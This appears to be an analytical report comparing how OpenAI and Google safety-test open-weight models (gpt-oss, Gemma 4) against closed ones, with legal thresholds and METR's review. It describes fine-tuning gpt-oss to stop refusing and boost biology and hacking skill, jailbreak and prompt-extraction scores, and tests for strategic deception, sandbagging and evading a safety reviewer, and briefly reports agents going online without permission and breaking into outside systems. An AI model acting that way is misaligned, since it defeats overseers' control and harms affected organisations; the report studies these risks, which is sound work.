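OpenAI may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the adjustments OpenAI can make, but OpenAI itself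 decides whether it has met them.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets slightly lighter requirements for open-source models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. None of the four includes testing for dangerous capabilities, so making a model open-source reduces a developer's paperwork but by itself hardly reduces its safety work.

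The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The lighter rules for open models no longer apply at this point, whatever the licence. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below it. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign the accompanying code of practice, according to TechCentral.ie, but the Act still applies to it.

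A model whose licence sets commercial limits probably doesn't qualify for the EU exemption for open models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require that anyone may use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and they reject licences that demand a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Muse Spark Open has such a condition. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business that, with its affiliates, earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model. TechCentral.ie connects Meta's open release with the exemption, which fits Muse Glimmer, the smaller model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, much better. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, probably qualifies.

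California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies the same requirements to open and closed models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a covered model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

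California's law also avoids part of the problem with marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's model, to show that its own model adds nothing.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the California and EU rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. In February, Microsoft instead aligned the scope of its own framework with the laws. Microsoft's first screen therefore does not cover an open model below the legal thresholds, unless Microsoft made it by extensive fine-tuning.

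### Which open models cross the thresholds

Developers rarely publish the number of training operations, but outsiders can estimate it. Training takes roughly six operations per token of training text for each active weight, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its weights for each token, so it would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion)). The table applies the same formula to other open models, on the assumption that the three smaller ones from Google, Microsoft and Meta use all their weights for every token.

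| Open model | Active weights (billions) | Tokens to reach the EU line, 10²⁵ (trillions) | Tokens to reach the California and New York line, 10²⁶ (trillions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 | 330 | 3,300 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 15 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 | 98 | 980 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | 56 | 560 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 | 41 | 410 |
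| Muse Spark Open | 42 | 40 | 400 |

For comparison, Meta trained its two Llama 4 models of 2025 on about 22 and 40 trillion tokens. With that much training data, only Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 3 would come near the EU line, and either could exceed it because the legal count includes training after the main run. The smaller models are probably well below the line. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which probably puts it above the line. None of these models seems likely to reach 10²⁶, so the California and New York duties attached to individual models would apply to the companies' largest closed systems.

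OpenAI's own figures suggest that gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the EU threshold. Its training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, each of which can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That gives a maximum of about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs usually reach half of the maximum or less. Lower-precision arithmetic would raise the figure, and the legal count may include work outside the main run. OpenAI was therefore probably under no legal duty to run the adversarial fine-tuning test. A competitor could also publish a similar model in Europe without such a test, even though OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b comes close to o4-mini, one of its closed reasoning models at the time, on the main capability tests.

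## What did OpenAI do before releasing gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI supplemented its usual tests by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and hacking. Outside experts criticised the method. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the "High" level, at which its framework requires special safeguards, and published the weights on 5 August 2025. The decision looks reasonable on the evidence OpenAI had, though it rested partly on a threshold that the company hasn't published. OpenAI's closed models have had much more protection once in use.

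### Two postponements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. He postponed it in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. On 12 July, he postponed the launch planned for the following week and gave no new date, saying that the team needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, a research lead at OpenAI, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire the model later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

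The delay somewhat harmed OpenAI's image. *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* (Phillips) presented it as a sign of how hard OpenAI found it to keep pace with Chinese open-source developers, even though its closed models were still months ahead.

OpenAI released gpt-oss 24 days after announcing the second postponement. It had given safety as the reason for the delay and later published what it had tested, so some of the extra safety work probably took place in those weeks. OpenAI told its outside reviewers to suggest only improvements it could make within 14 business days, and the delay lasted 16. Neither OpenAI nor the reviewers say when the review took place, so the similar lengths could be a coincidence.

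### The three questions in the model card

In its model card, OpenAI asked three questions and answered no to each. One was whether gpt-oss-120b, as released, already reaches "High" in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in AI self-improvement. The other two were the absolute and marginal questions described above: whether an adversary could retrain the model to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether its release would advance open models in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

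OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, agreed that the retrained model fell short of High in both domains. Under OpenAI's framework, the group advises the company's leadership, which makes the release decision. OpenAI doesn't mention the group when it reports its comparison with other open models.

OpenAI ran the dangerous-capability tests only on the larger model and in effect inferred a rating for the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. That is sensible in terms of capability, since an attacker who wants the most capable model would take the larger one. But it doesn't account for how many more people own a computer that can run the smaller model.

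OpenAI ran its ordinary safety tests on both gpt-oss models and compared them with o4-mini, a closed model of similar ability. They refused forbidden requests about as reliably as o4-mini and resisted known jailbreaks about as well. They were worse than o4-mini at putting the deploying company's instructions ahead of the user's. In a test where a user tries to extract the company's confidential instructions, gpt-oss-120b protected them 83% of the time and o4-mini 99%. In another, where a user tries to trick the model into granting access it should refuse, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, the smaller gpt-oss model 64% and o4-mini 92%.

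OpenAI couldn't explain the gap, and pointed out that companies can train the models further to make them more robust. The weakness matters more in an open model than in a closed one, because the written instructions may be the only safeguard a small host has.

### Retraining the model to do harm

For the retraining test, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars and could collect specialised data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

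The $1 million budget is generous. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, it would buy about a quarter as much computation as the model's main training run used. This is the imagined attacker's budget, and OpenAI hasn't said what the study itself cost, so the figure can't be used to estimate the company's safety spending.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with some care they preserved its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be better at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They used the same internal tools that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and few outside attackers could match those tools.

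OpenAI didn't do this extra training for AI self-improvement, the third danger its framework tracks. It reasoned that gpt-oss was far from High in that domain and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks, so a little more training would probably not change the result. OpenAI did test gpt-oss on such tasks without the extra training. On one test, in which a model tries to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, the gpt-oss models scored two points below o4-mini.

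Wallace and colleagues compared a retrained gpt-oss with closed and open models. They used OpenAI's closed model o3 to represent what a determined person could already get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers, to represent what anyone could already download. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a retrained gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 should be below High too.

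The table gives the results for the retrained versions of gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the three open models |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below | Within noise |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
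| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | No baseline | Three points below | No comparison |
| Break-ins on simulated networks, without hints | None | No baseline | Both 0% | No comparison |

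The expert scores are of different kinds. The 80% for laboratory know-how treats the experts' most common answer as their joint answer. A strong individual expert scores 63%, which all the models beat. The one-point lead over o3 on that test is also uncertain, because o3 ranks first in OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version rather than the near-final one in the study.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more biology tests with the team. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also had people test the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio judged the retrained model less reliable than o3 overall and found that it had less depth.

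Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Heavy specialised training didn't unlock much hidden ability, which is reassuring about how capable the model can be made. But the first two changes are the cheap ones, so an attacker with much less money than the one in the study could probably achieve most of the improvement.

Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and the retrained one didn't try the browser 74% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three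 quarters of the professional ones. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws might be willing to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk, because the retrained model was generally weaker than o3 and, on most biology tests, not far ahead of the other open models. The other open models had no browser in most tests, which made the comparison a stricter test of their conclusion. They accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

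### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the retraining method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published its own account in October 2025.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a retrained o4-mini. It then met with the researchers in what OpenAI's model card describes as a one-hour question session. So OpenAI tried its method on a closed model first and applied it to gpt-oss-120b after hearing the reviewers' advice. This slightly weakens the idea that only open models get adversarial fine-tuning, but o4-mini had been on sale for months, so OpenAI seems to have used it to practice the method.

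METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Seven concerned how to draw out the model's full abilities, and six proposed further tests. The rest were one suggested safeguard and three requests for information. OpenAI responded to the urgent ones with real changes:

- It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, and ran all the models again.
- It added biology training material closer to what ProtocolQA tests.
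- It described the imagined attacker's skills and resources.
- It reported separately how the model did once it no longer refused, so that readers could tell unwillingness from inability.
- It showed, for one evaluation, how scores changed when the model had more computing time for each answer.

OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. The difference probably comes from a request for clear criteria for a High rating, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

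OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model generate several attempts on every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little from doing it on the rest. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that nothing else measured the same skill. The last was to estimate how well an open model could substitute for a closed one when the closed one refuses. OpenAI thought this would show little because its closed models rarely refused the test questions, which were mostly harmless. METR reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations, so these three probably came from the other reviewers.

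Of the requests that OpenAI left partly unanswered, the most important was for clear criteria. OpenAI told METR that it decides by a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't reveal them, so outsiders can't tell what score would have led to a High rating. METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A single test may therefore have kept o3 from a High rating, and gpt-oss-120b's own rating was based partly on a comparison with o3.

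METR says it didn't evaluate the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI asked it to judge whether the criteria for High were clear, but not whether they were valid. METR also left out attackers with more resources than the one in the study. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result, which others could misuse. Safeguards were in scope under an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines, but not under the final one.

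METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### How well the conclusion has held up

OpenAI's conclusion depends on how hard its researchers tried, which rival models they chose for comparison, and when they ran the tests. Their effort seems to have been serious, and several methods gave similar results. But Wallace and colleagues admit that they had little specialised data, no real-world examples of previously unknown security flaws, and only simple tools for the model. Many of the hacking failures came from poor planning, which better software around a model can partly correct. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss stays the same while such software improves, so OpenAI's mid-2025 results may understate what an attacker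 could do with it at the end of 2026.

This probably matters little in practice, because that attacker could instead download a stronger model released since, such as Qwen3.5, Mistral Large 3 or Muse Spark Open. But when OpenAI made the decision, it couldn't have counted on other companies releasing these models.

The choice of comparison models also helped OpenAI's case for release. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the process, and they were strong enough that OpenAI could say gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the open frontier. SecureBio had finished its tests by then, so its published comparison covers only R1, which the retrained gpt-oss beat. OpenAI's claim would have been harder to defend with R1 as the only comparison. Releasing later therefore made the model's contribution look smaller, regardless of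 any safety work.

OpenAI's answer also depends on counting all tests equally. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of all three open models, even before retraining. OpenAI built this test from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that weren't online, so a model can't score well by remembering a published answer. If practical troubleshooting is the main obstacle for a would-be attacker, this result matters more than several ties on other tests. However, every model, including o3, scored below the 36.4% that a strong expert achieves, so the open models that gpt-oss beat were weak at this task.

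OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models only on biology. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, on the grounds that its best released models were still well below High, so the study can't show whether gpt-oss advanced what open models could do in hacking. That omission was defensible in August 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI had rated a closed model "Critical" for hacking, and leaving out the comparison in a new release would be hard to justify.

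Wallace and colleagues foresaw part of this. They warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. In their 2025 abstract, they wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited. Test scores can't support a claim that broad, since most of the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

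### What only the closed models got

OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new closed flagship, on 7 August 2025, two days after gpt-oss. It treated the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. ChatGPT agent, a closed product released in July, already had the same rating. So while OpenAI was testing whether an attacker could push gpt-oss up to High, it had already rated its best closed models at that level. It could still sell them because it controlled the servers. Automated monitors screened conversations about biology and blocked dangerous answers, and OpenAI could ban users who kept trying to get them.

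OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5 with partners that included the American and British government AI institutes. METR evaluated GPT-5, including its ability to carry out long software tasks, but for gpt-oss it reviewed a method and results. The two efforts had different purposes, and much of the work on GPT-5 went into testing filters that gpt-oss doesn't have. Even so, given the number of hours, GPT-5 may have received more safety work than gpt-oss before release as well as after it. However, OpenAI ran its own attack on gpt-oss-120b, assuming an attacker with a large budget, and hasn't reported doing the same for GPT-5.

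The ordinary safety training for gpt-oss was similar to that for OpenAI's recent closed models. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) promises users the same safety standards, and the refusal scores mostly support this. OpenAI chose not to train the models' written reasoning to look harmless, so that researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning may therefore contain harmful or false text. OpenAI filters or summarises the reasoning in its own products, but tells companies that run gpt-oss to do this themselves before showing it to users.

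The contrast was larger in 2026. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model frequently ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. A day later it launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, OpenAI had tested whether Sol respects explicit restrictions, admits when its search tool is broken, and tries to get around an automated safety reviewer. OpenAI reported that in these tests the model failed less often than GPT-6 Sol on the first two behaviors and never tried to get around the reviewer.

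OpenAI could run such tests on an open model, and could also decide not to release one. The gpt-oss model card reports few such tests, perhaps because they became urgent only after OpenAI's agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in mid-2026. Since gpt-oss was released in 2025, it would be unfair to blame it for lacking them.

Other safety work, such as monitoring, is possible only while OpenAI runs the model. When one of its agents went online without permission on 20 September 2026, monitoring detected it quickly, though the agent still ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused part of its training. OpenAI has no equivalent monitoring for downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

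### After the release

OpenAI paid for some testing after the release. On release day it opened a public red-teaming contest with a $500,000 prize fund, and promised to publish a report and a set of test questions based on the confirmed findings. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by a Munich research centre whose team was among the top 20, reports that more than 5,900 people took part and over 600 entries made the ranking. That team studied weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning about whether to refuse. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight software, says the judges chose its project on the systems that companies build around a model as one of ten top entries.

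The contest concerned gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had left out of its retraining study, so the smaller model did get some specific attention. The contest's $500,000 is one of the few public dollar amounts for safety work on any open model. The findings could help companies that add their own safeguards, and OpenAI could use them in later models, including closed ones.

OpenAI has had few occasions since gpt-oss to repeat its worst-case study, and it has probably not had to run the full test on a new general-purpose open model. In October 2025 it published open guard models, which were retrained from gpt-oss, and it says it applied the earlier results to them without repeating the study. OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes no open-weight model, though it could leave out a minor one. OpenAI's current closed models are far stronger than o3, so an open model derived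 from one of them might well fail the test that gpt-oss passed. That would be a safety reason not to release one, but OpenAI would also have a commercial reason.

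## Does Google test Gemma as it tests Gemini?

Judging by what it has published, Google tests Gemma much less than Gemini. It checks both lines for forbidden content, but among recent models it reports tests for help with weapons, hacking and other severe dangers only for Gemini, though it ran some of these tests on earlier Gemma models. Google's best argument for the difference is that a small model needs less testing once a stronger relative has passed. That is reasonable for Gemma 4, the open-weight family it released in April 2026, but it depends on how much a hostile user could gain by retraining the model. Google hasn't shown this, and it has published nothing for Gemma 4 like OpenAI's retraining study.

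### What Google says is the same

Google has made two different claims of equal treatment for Gemma 4. In its launch post, Google DeepMind promises the same "infrastructure security protocols", which apply to Google's systems, not to what the model can do. These protocols matter to a bank that wants to install Gemma, because someone who tampered with the weights could hide a weakness in them. But Google also lists the promise under the heading "Safety" on its product page.

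Google DeepMind made a stronger claim in the model card, where it wrote that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". Read literally, this would include the weapons and hacking tests that Google runs on Gemini. A narrower reading, that Gemma gets the same tests for forbidden content, fits the rest of the card better, because the card goes on to describe only those tests.

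Google makes a similar claim in El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues' *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and adds that it upholds the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. Upholding them may have required little, since a small open model may not count as a frontier model.

### The tests on Gemma 4

Google filtered child sexual abuse material out of Gemma's training data at several stages and also removed some personal information. It says it filtered for quality and safety too, but doesn't say whether this removed texts on pathogens or weapons. Removing such texts is the kind of filtering most likely to keep working after someone downloads the model to misuse it.

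After training, Google used automated tests and human reviewers to look for five kinds of forbidden output: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content (such as encouraging suicide or giving instructions for harmful activities), sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. These tests don't measure what a model knows, so one that knew a great deal about nerve agents but always refused to discuss them would do well.

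Google ran all of these tests without safety filters around the model, which is appropriate for an open release. Users who want filters can add ShieldGemma, Google's open guard model.

Google reports "major improvements" over Gemma 3 in every category, "minimal policy violations" at every model size, and few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures. A fall in violations from 10% to 5% and a fall from 1% to 0.1% could both count as major, but they would mean very different things to a company that planned to run the model without filters. Google publishes more numbers for its closed models, though they aren't always informative. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that the closed model's card has scores for safety, tone and refusals, but complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the accompanying safety report meant.

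Google also publishes each Gemma 4 model in two versions, one trained further to follow instructions and one as it came out of the main training run. The second has probably had no training to refuse requests, so a hostile user would have no refusals to remove. It is harder to use because it continues a text instead of answering a question, but a little fine-tuning can fix that. Google doesn't say whether its safety results cover this version. If they don't, they leave out the version a hostile user is more likely to want.

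Neither the card nor the technical report includes tests for chemical, biological or hacking capabilities, or any adversarial fine-tuning. Google doesn't appear to have published such tests of Gemma 4 elsewhere, though it may have run some. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, writes that fine-tuning Gemma erodes its safety training, and that the damage grows with the number of weights trained. This is a vendor's summary, not a study, but it agrees with what Casper and colleagues found for open-weight models in general.

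### What Google reported for Gemini

Gemma 4 comes from the research behind Gemini 3, so Gemini 3 Pro is the natural comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests in five areas. Google has set one or more critical capability levels in each area, and in some areas also a lower alert threshold as a warning to look more closely.

| Danger | How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro | Result |
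|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Sets of questions; experts who tried to extract more help than a web search gives | Mostly accurate, but too little detail or novelty to help much beyond saving time |
| Hacking | 12 hard challenges on single skills; 13 simulated attacks from start to finish | Solved 11 of 12 and 0 of 13; passed the alert threshold |
| Manipulation | 610 people, some of whom talked to the chatbot and some of whom read written arguments | Beat the written arguments on most measures, but no clear gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
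| Automating AI research | Engineering tasks that take people several hours | Well below the alert threshold |
| Undermining human control | 11 tests of whether it understands its own situation; 4 of whether it can avoid detection | Passed 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 |

Google concluded that the model had reached none of Google's critical levels. The company ran some of the tests, including the full set of weapons tests, on a slightly earlier version and made limited further checks on the final one.

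The hacking tests show how much effort Google puts into drawing out a closed model's abilities. Gemini 3 Pro could run commands and programs and search the web, and Google gave it 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, only one of which had to work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its siblings had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts, which Google counted because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Because the model had passed the alert threshold, Google kept extra protections as a precaution.

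Independent groups, which Google doesn't name, also tested the model in all five areas. Those testing it on chemical and biological weapons found that it could save time for people with technical training, while untrained people got little from it and were sometimes worse off. Another group sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism. A third group found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm from this deception very unlikely because the model was poor at hiding what it did.

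Google also drew on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who had AI help with laboratory work to novices who had only the internet. The AI models used included Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, co-funded the trial, which probably cost far more than another set of multiple-choice questions would have.

By October 2026 Google was doing even more safety work on its closed models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, according to thezvi. Its contents show that Google now also examines whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. The report has separate chapters on how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, on monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and on access for trusted users.

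Google could also choose who got Argon first, and it started with vetted cybersecurity defenders while taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access programme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It planned to give those defenders and its own teams a version without the hacking guardrails, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported. Google's framework classes such restricted releases as "low-risk", according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Google therefore accepts that a model's danger depends partly on who can use it, and by that reasoning an open release deserves the most caution.

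### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 4

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024. In *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on those models, the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind acknowledged that the release was irreversible, that the harms of open models were not yet well defined, and that it couldn't stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes. The team thought the release would add very little to overall risk because larger systems were already available. Google's *Gemma Model Card* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the subjects of its tests but gives no scores for them.

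Google published its most extensive Gemma test results for Gemma 2, in June 2024. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the model had little knowledge relevant to weapons. It also covers hacking, persuasion, and whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. On one set of 76 hacking challenges, the largest Gemma 2 model solved 34 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's leading closed model, solved 62. Google has published no such comparison for Gemma 4, though one would answer much of this section's question.

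*Gemma 3* (2025) says that rigorous risk assessment is necessary because releasing weights is irreversible, but the Gemma Team did less of it this time. The team now reasoned that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It therefore gave Gemma 3 a streamlined set of tests, and Google would reserve deeper ones for models that might pose a heightened risk. The one exception was a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons, which the team added because Gemma 3 had become better at science. The team again judged the model's knowledge to be low.

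The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* repeats, nearly word for word, the Gemma 3 report's sentence about balancing development speed with targeted safety testing. It omits the sentences about irreversibility and the rule of thumb. It also omits the weapons test, which Google said it ran on Gemma 3 because that model was better at science, even though Google describes Gemma 4 as a leap in science performance. The report still cites the 2024 announcement of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google had revised twice by the end of 2025. The safety section looks like a shortened version of older text, so the missing sentences may not reflect a new decision. Google still promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks.

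Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities therefore grew from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 and shrank after that, while those for Gemini grew. Google may have published less of its Gemma testing, which would account for some of the decline. But it said in 2025 that it was doing less, and the simplest explanation for the further decline with Gemma 4 is that Google took the same policy a step further. Weakness can't explain the decline, because Gemma 4 is far more capable than Gemma 2 was. A likelier explanation is that Google now has much more thorough tests of Gemini to rely on.

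This counts against the prediction that open models get extra tests because developers can't recall them. Google made the irreversibility argument most clearly in 2025, in the report where it cut the tests.

### Is Gemma 4 weak enough to skip the tests?

Gemini 2.5 is a useful comparison because it was the first generation for which Google reported results against its critical capability levels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers disclose, credits Google with publishing weapons tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in moderate detail, with numbers. The table compares general ability, using figures from the Gemma 4 model card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

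| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 84.3% | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| Very hard expert questions, without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | Not reported | 19.5% | 21.6% | 37.5% |
| University-level questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | 49.7% | 76.9% | 68.0% | 81.0% |
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 70.7% | 88.4% | 89.5% | 91.8% |

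The largest Gemma 4 model comes within about two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of these tests and beats it on the fourth. Google had tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with weapons and hacking. Ten months after releasing the final version of that closed model, it let anyone download a model of roughly equal general ability and published no such tests for it. Part of the jump in scores from Gemma 3 arises because Google tested only Gemma 4 with step-by-step reasoning, but users of Gemma 4 can use that reasoning too.

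Scores on public exams can overstate how close two models are in ability. A small model usually stores fewer obscure details than a large one, and those details may be what a would-be weapon maker lacks. Small models may also lose track of long tasks more often, which would make them worse at hacking.

Google's rule of thumb still gives it a fairly good defence for April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most advanced closed model at the time, had passed the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents. If Gemma 4 is weaker than both at everything dangerous, it is below the critical levels too. The trial with laboratory novices is also somewhat reassuring, because it included a model about as capable as Gemma 4.

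Gemini's results don't fully establish that Gemma is safe, because users can retrain Gemma in ways they can't retrain Gemini. Google draws out Gemini's abilities with tools, instructions and repeated attempts, so its results show what Gemini can do without retraining. Suppose that danger could be scored, that the critical level is 70, and that Gemini 3 Pro scores 60 and Gemma 4 scores 50. If hostile fine-tuning adds 5 points, Gemma reaches 55, which is still below Gemini's score. If it adds 25, Gemma reaches 75 and passes the critical level without anyone having measured it. The assurance that Gemini's results provide therefore depends on how far Gemma is behind Gemini, compared with how much retraining adds.

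OpenAI's study of gpt-oss suggests that heavy specialised retraining adds little. If the same is true of Gemma, Google is probably right about Gemma 4. But OpenAI studied a different model with a different training history, so the result may not carry over.

Google also cannot claim that Gemma 4 was too weak to deserve the kind of test that OpenAI ran. Google's product page includes a chart of scores from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Gemma 4 31B scores 1,451 and gpt-oss-120b scores 1,354. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Gemma's answer about 64% of the time. They may be rewarding style as much as ability, but by this measure gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI tested with adversarial fine-tuning, was the weaker model.

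Google could better argue that Gemma 4 adds little marginal risk. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, score slightly above it on the same chart, so by April 2026 an attacker had alternatives that didn't exist when OpenAI made its decision. But those models are many times larger. Google advertises that Gemma 4 31B fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor and that compressed versions run on ordinary consumer cards, so more people can run it and afford to retrain it.

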